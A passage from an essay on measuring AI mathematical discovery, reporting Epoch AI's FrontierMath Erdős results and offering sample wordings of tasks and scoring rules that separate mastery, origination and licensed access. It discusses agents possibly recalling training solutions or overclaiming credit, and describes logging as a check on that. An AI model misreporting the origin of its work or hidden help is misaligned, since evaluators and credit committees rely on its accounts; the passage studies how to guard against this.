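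A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no network connection but can consult a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly the statement that was set. Every model is tested on the same list, so its failures are counted too. Companies, by contrast, have often announced their successes without disclosing how many problems they tried.

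In results Epoch AI published on 1 September, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. If we treat the 68 as a sample of similar problems, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model that solved none could still have a rate of up to about 5%. By themselves, the results are only weak evidence that Astra is better than the others.

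Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. One of the five goes back to 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

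Astra's repeated successes are also evidence about whether it recalled its solutions. By Adamczewski and Bloom's first assessment, its six disproofs of one conjecture contain three distinct arguments, and so do its four proofs of another. A model reproducing one forgotten paper would be unlikely to produce three different proofs. However, the two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture appear to be essentially the same. Recall would explain that, but so would one approach being the easiest for this model to find.

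Solving an open problem does not always require a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A solution also does not show that the agent worked without human help. Epoch AI could rule out such help because it ran the models itself. By contrast, OpenAI said that a single agent given a single prompt had produced nearly every paper in its October release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

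Open problems also stop being fresh once they are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks progress on the set, reported at the end of October that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 since August. OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. None of the models tested had a published training cut-off later than June, so none could have learned these solutions in training. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before the model's training ended. This relies on accurate cut-off dates and would miss a proof that a company had kept private and used in training.

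Finally, the Lean checker does not require a model to explain anything. Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians do not yet properly understand the five proofs, and that the hardest will take some time to understand. FrontierMath Erdős is therefore a good test of discovery but not of mastery. The delivery firm would also need the explanation.

### Wording the goal for each purpose

A firm that only wants its vans loaded well, by an algorithm it can repair, has no reason to mention origination. It could write:

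> Submit an algorithm that leaves at least 5% less empty space than our current method on last year's loads. Use any source you have permission to open, and name those you use. Then explain each step and solve at least 18 of 20 new loading problems without outside sources.

Mastery is also enough for training, provided that the fresh problems exercise the skill the trainer wants. To train discovery, the trainer has to include problems that the studied methods do not solve:

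> You may study any worked solutions during practice. You will then lose access to them and receive 100 problems of at least ten kinds, including some that the methods you studied won't solve. Your reward is the share of these problems you solve.

To measure discovery, origination has to stay, but the evaluator should be responsible for it. An evaluator who chooses the problems, runs the machines and keeps the log does not need to take the agent's word for anything. The condition then belongs in the scoring rule instead of in the agent's instructions:

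> We count a problem only if nobody had published a solution before the model's training ended, the model had no access to a private solution, and our log records no human help during the run.

An open problem with a long record of failed attempts satisfies most of the first condition. If a problem's solution is withheld, the evaluator also has to trust whoever holds the solution.

Someone who wants to confirm a result can let the agent master as much published mathematics as it likes, but needs a log showing that it did not see the first derivation. The agent should also run on a different model:

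> Derive this result again, using a different model from the one that first derived it. Do not open the first derivation or anything based on it. You may use other published work, but list every earlier result you rely on.

If a second derivation relies on the same faulty lemma as the first, this list lets a reader notice.

For a firm that must avoid a competitor's code, neither mastery nor origination is relevant. The firm needs a record of access and a clear statement of what it forbids:

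> Do not open the competitor's code or any summary of it. You may use any other source. A program you cannot change will record everything you open.

This wording covers only the agent's work. If the code may have been in the training data, the firm has to ask the model's developer or choose another model.

To assign credit for a discovery, a committee has to keep origination in the goal. It should base credit on the records and allow for ideas whose origin nobody can establish, or it will reward the most confident claim:

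> For each main idea, say whether you worked it out, took it from a source, or do not know. We will credit you with discovering an idea only if the complete log and a search of earlier work support this. Otherwise, we will credit the source if we know it, or record the origin as unknown.

Under this rule, an originator that kept no records would get no credit for its discovery. This may be unfair, but without records the committee could not tell the originator from a well-prepared recipient.
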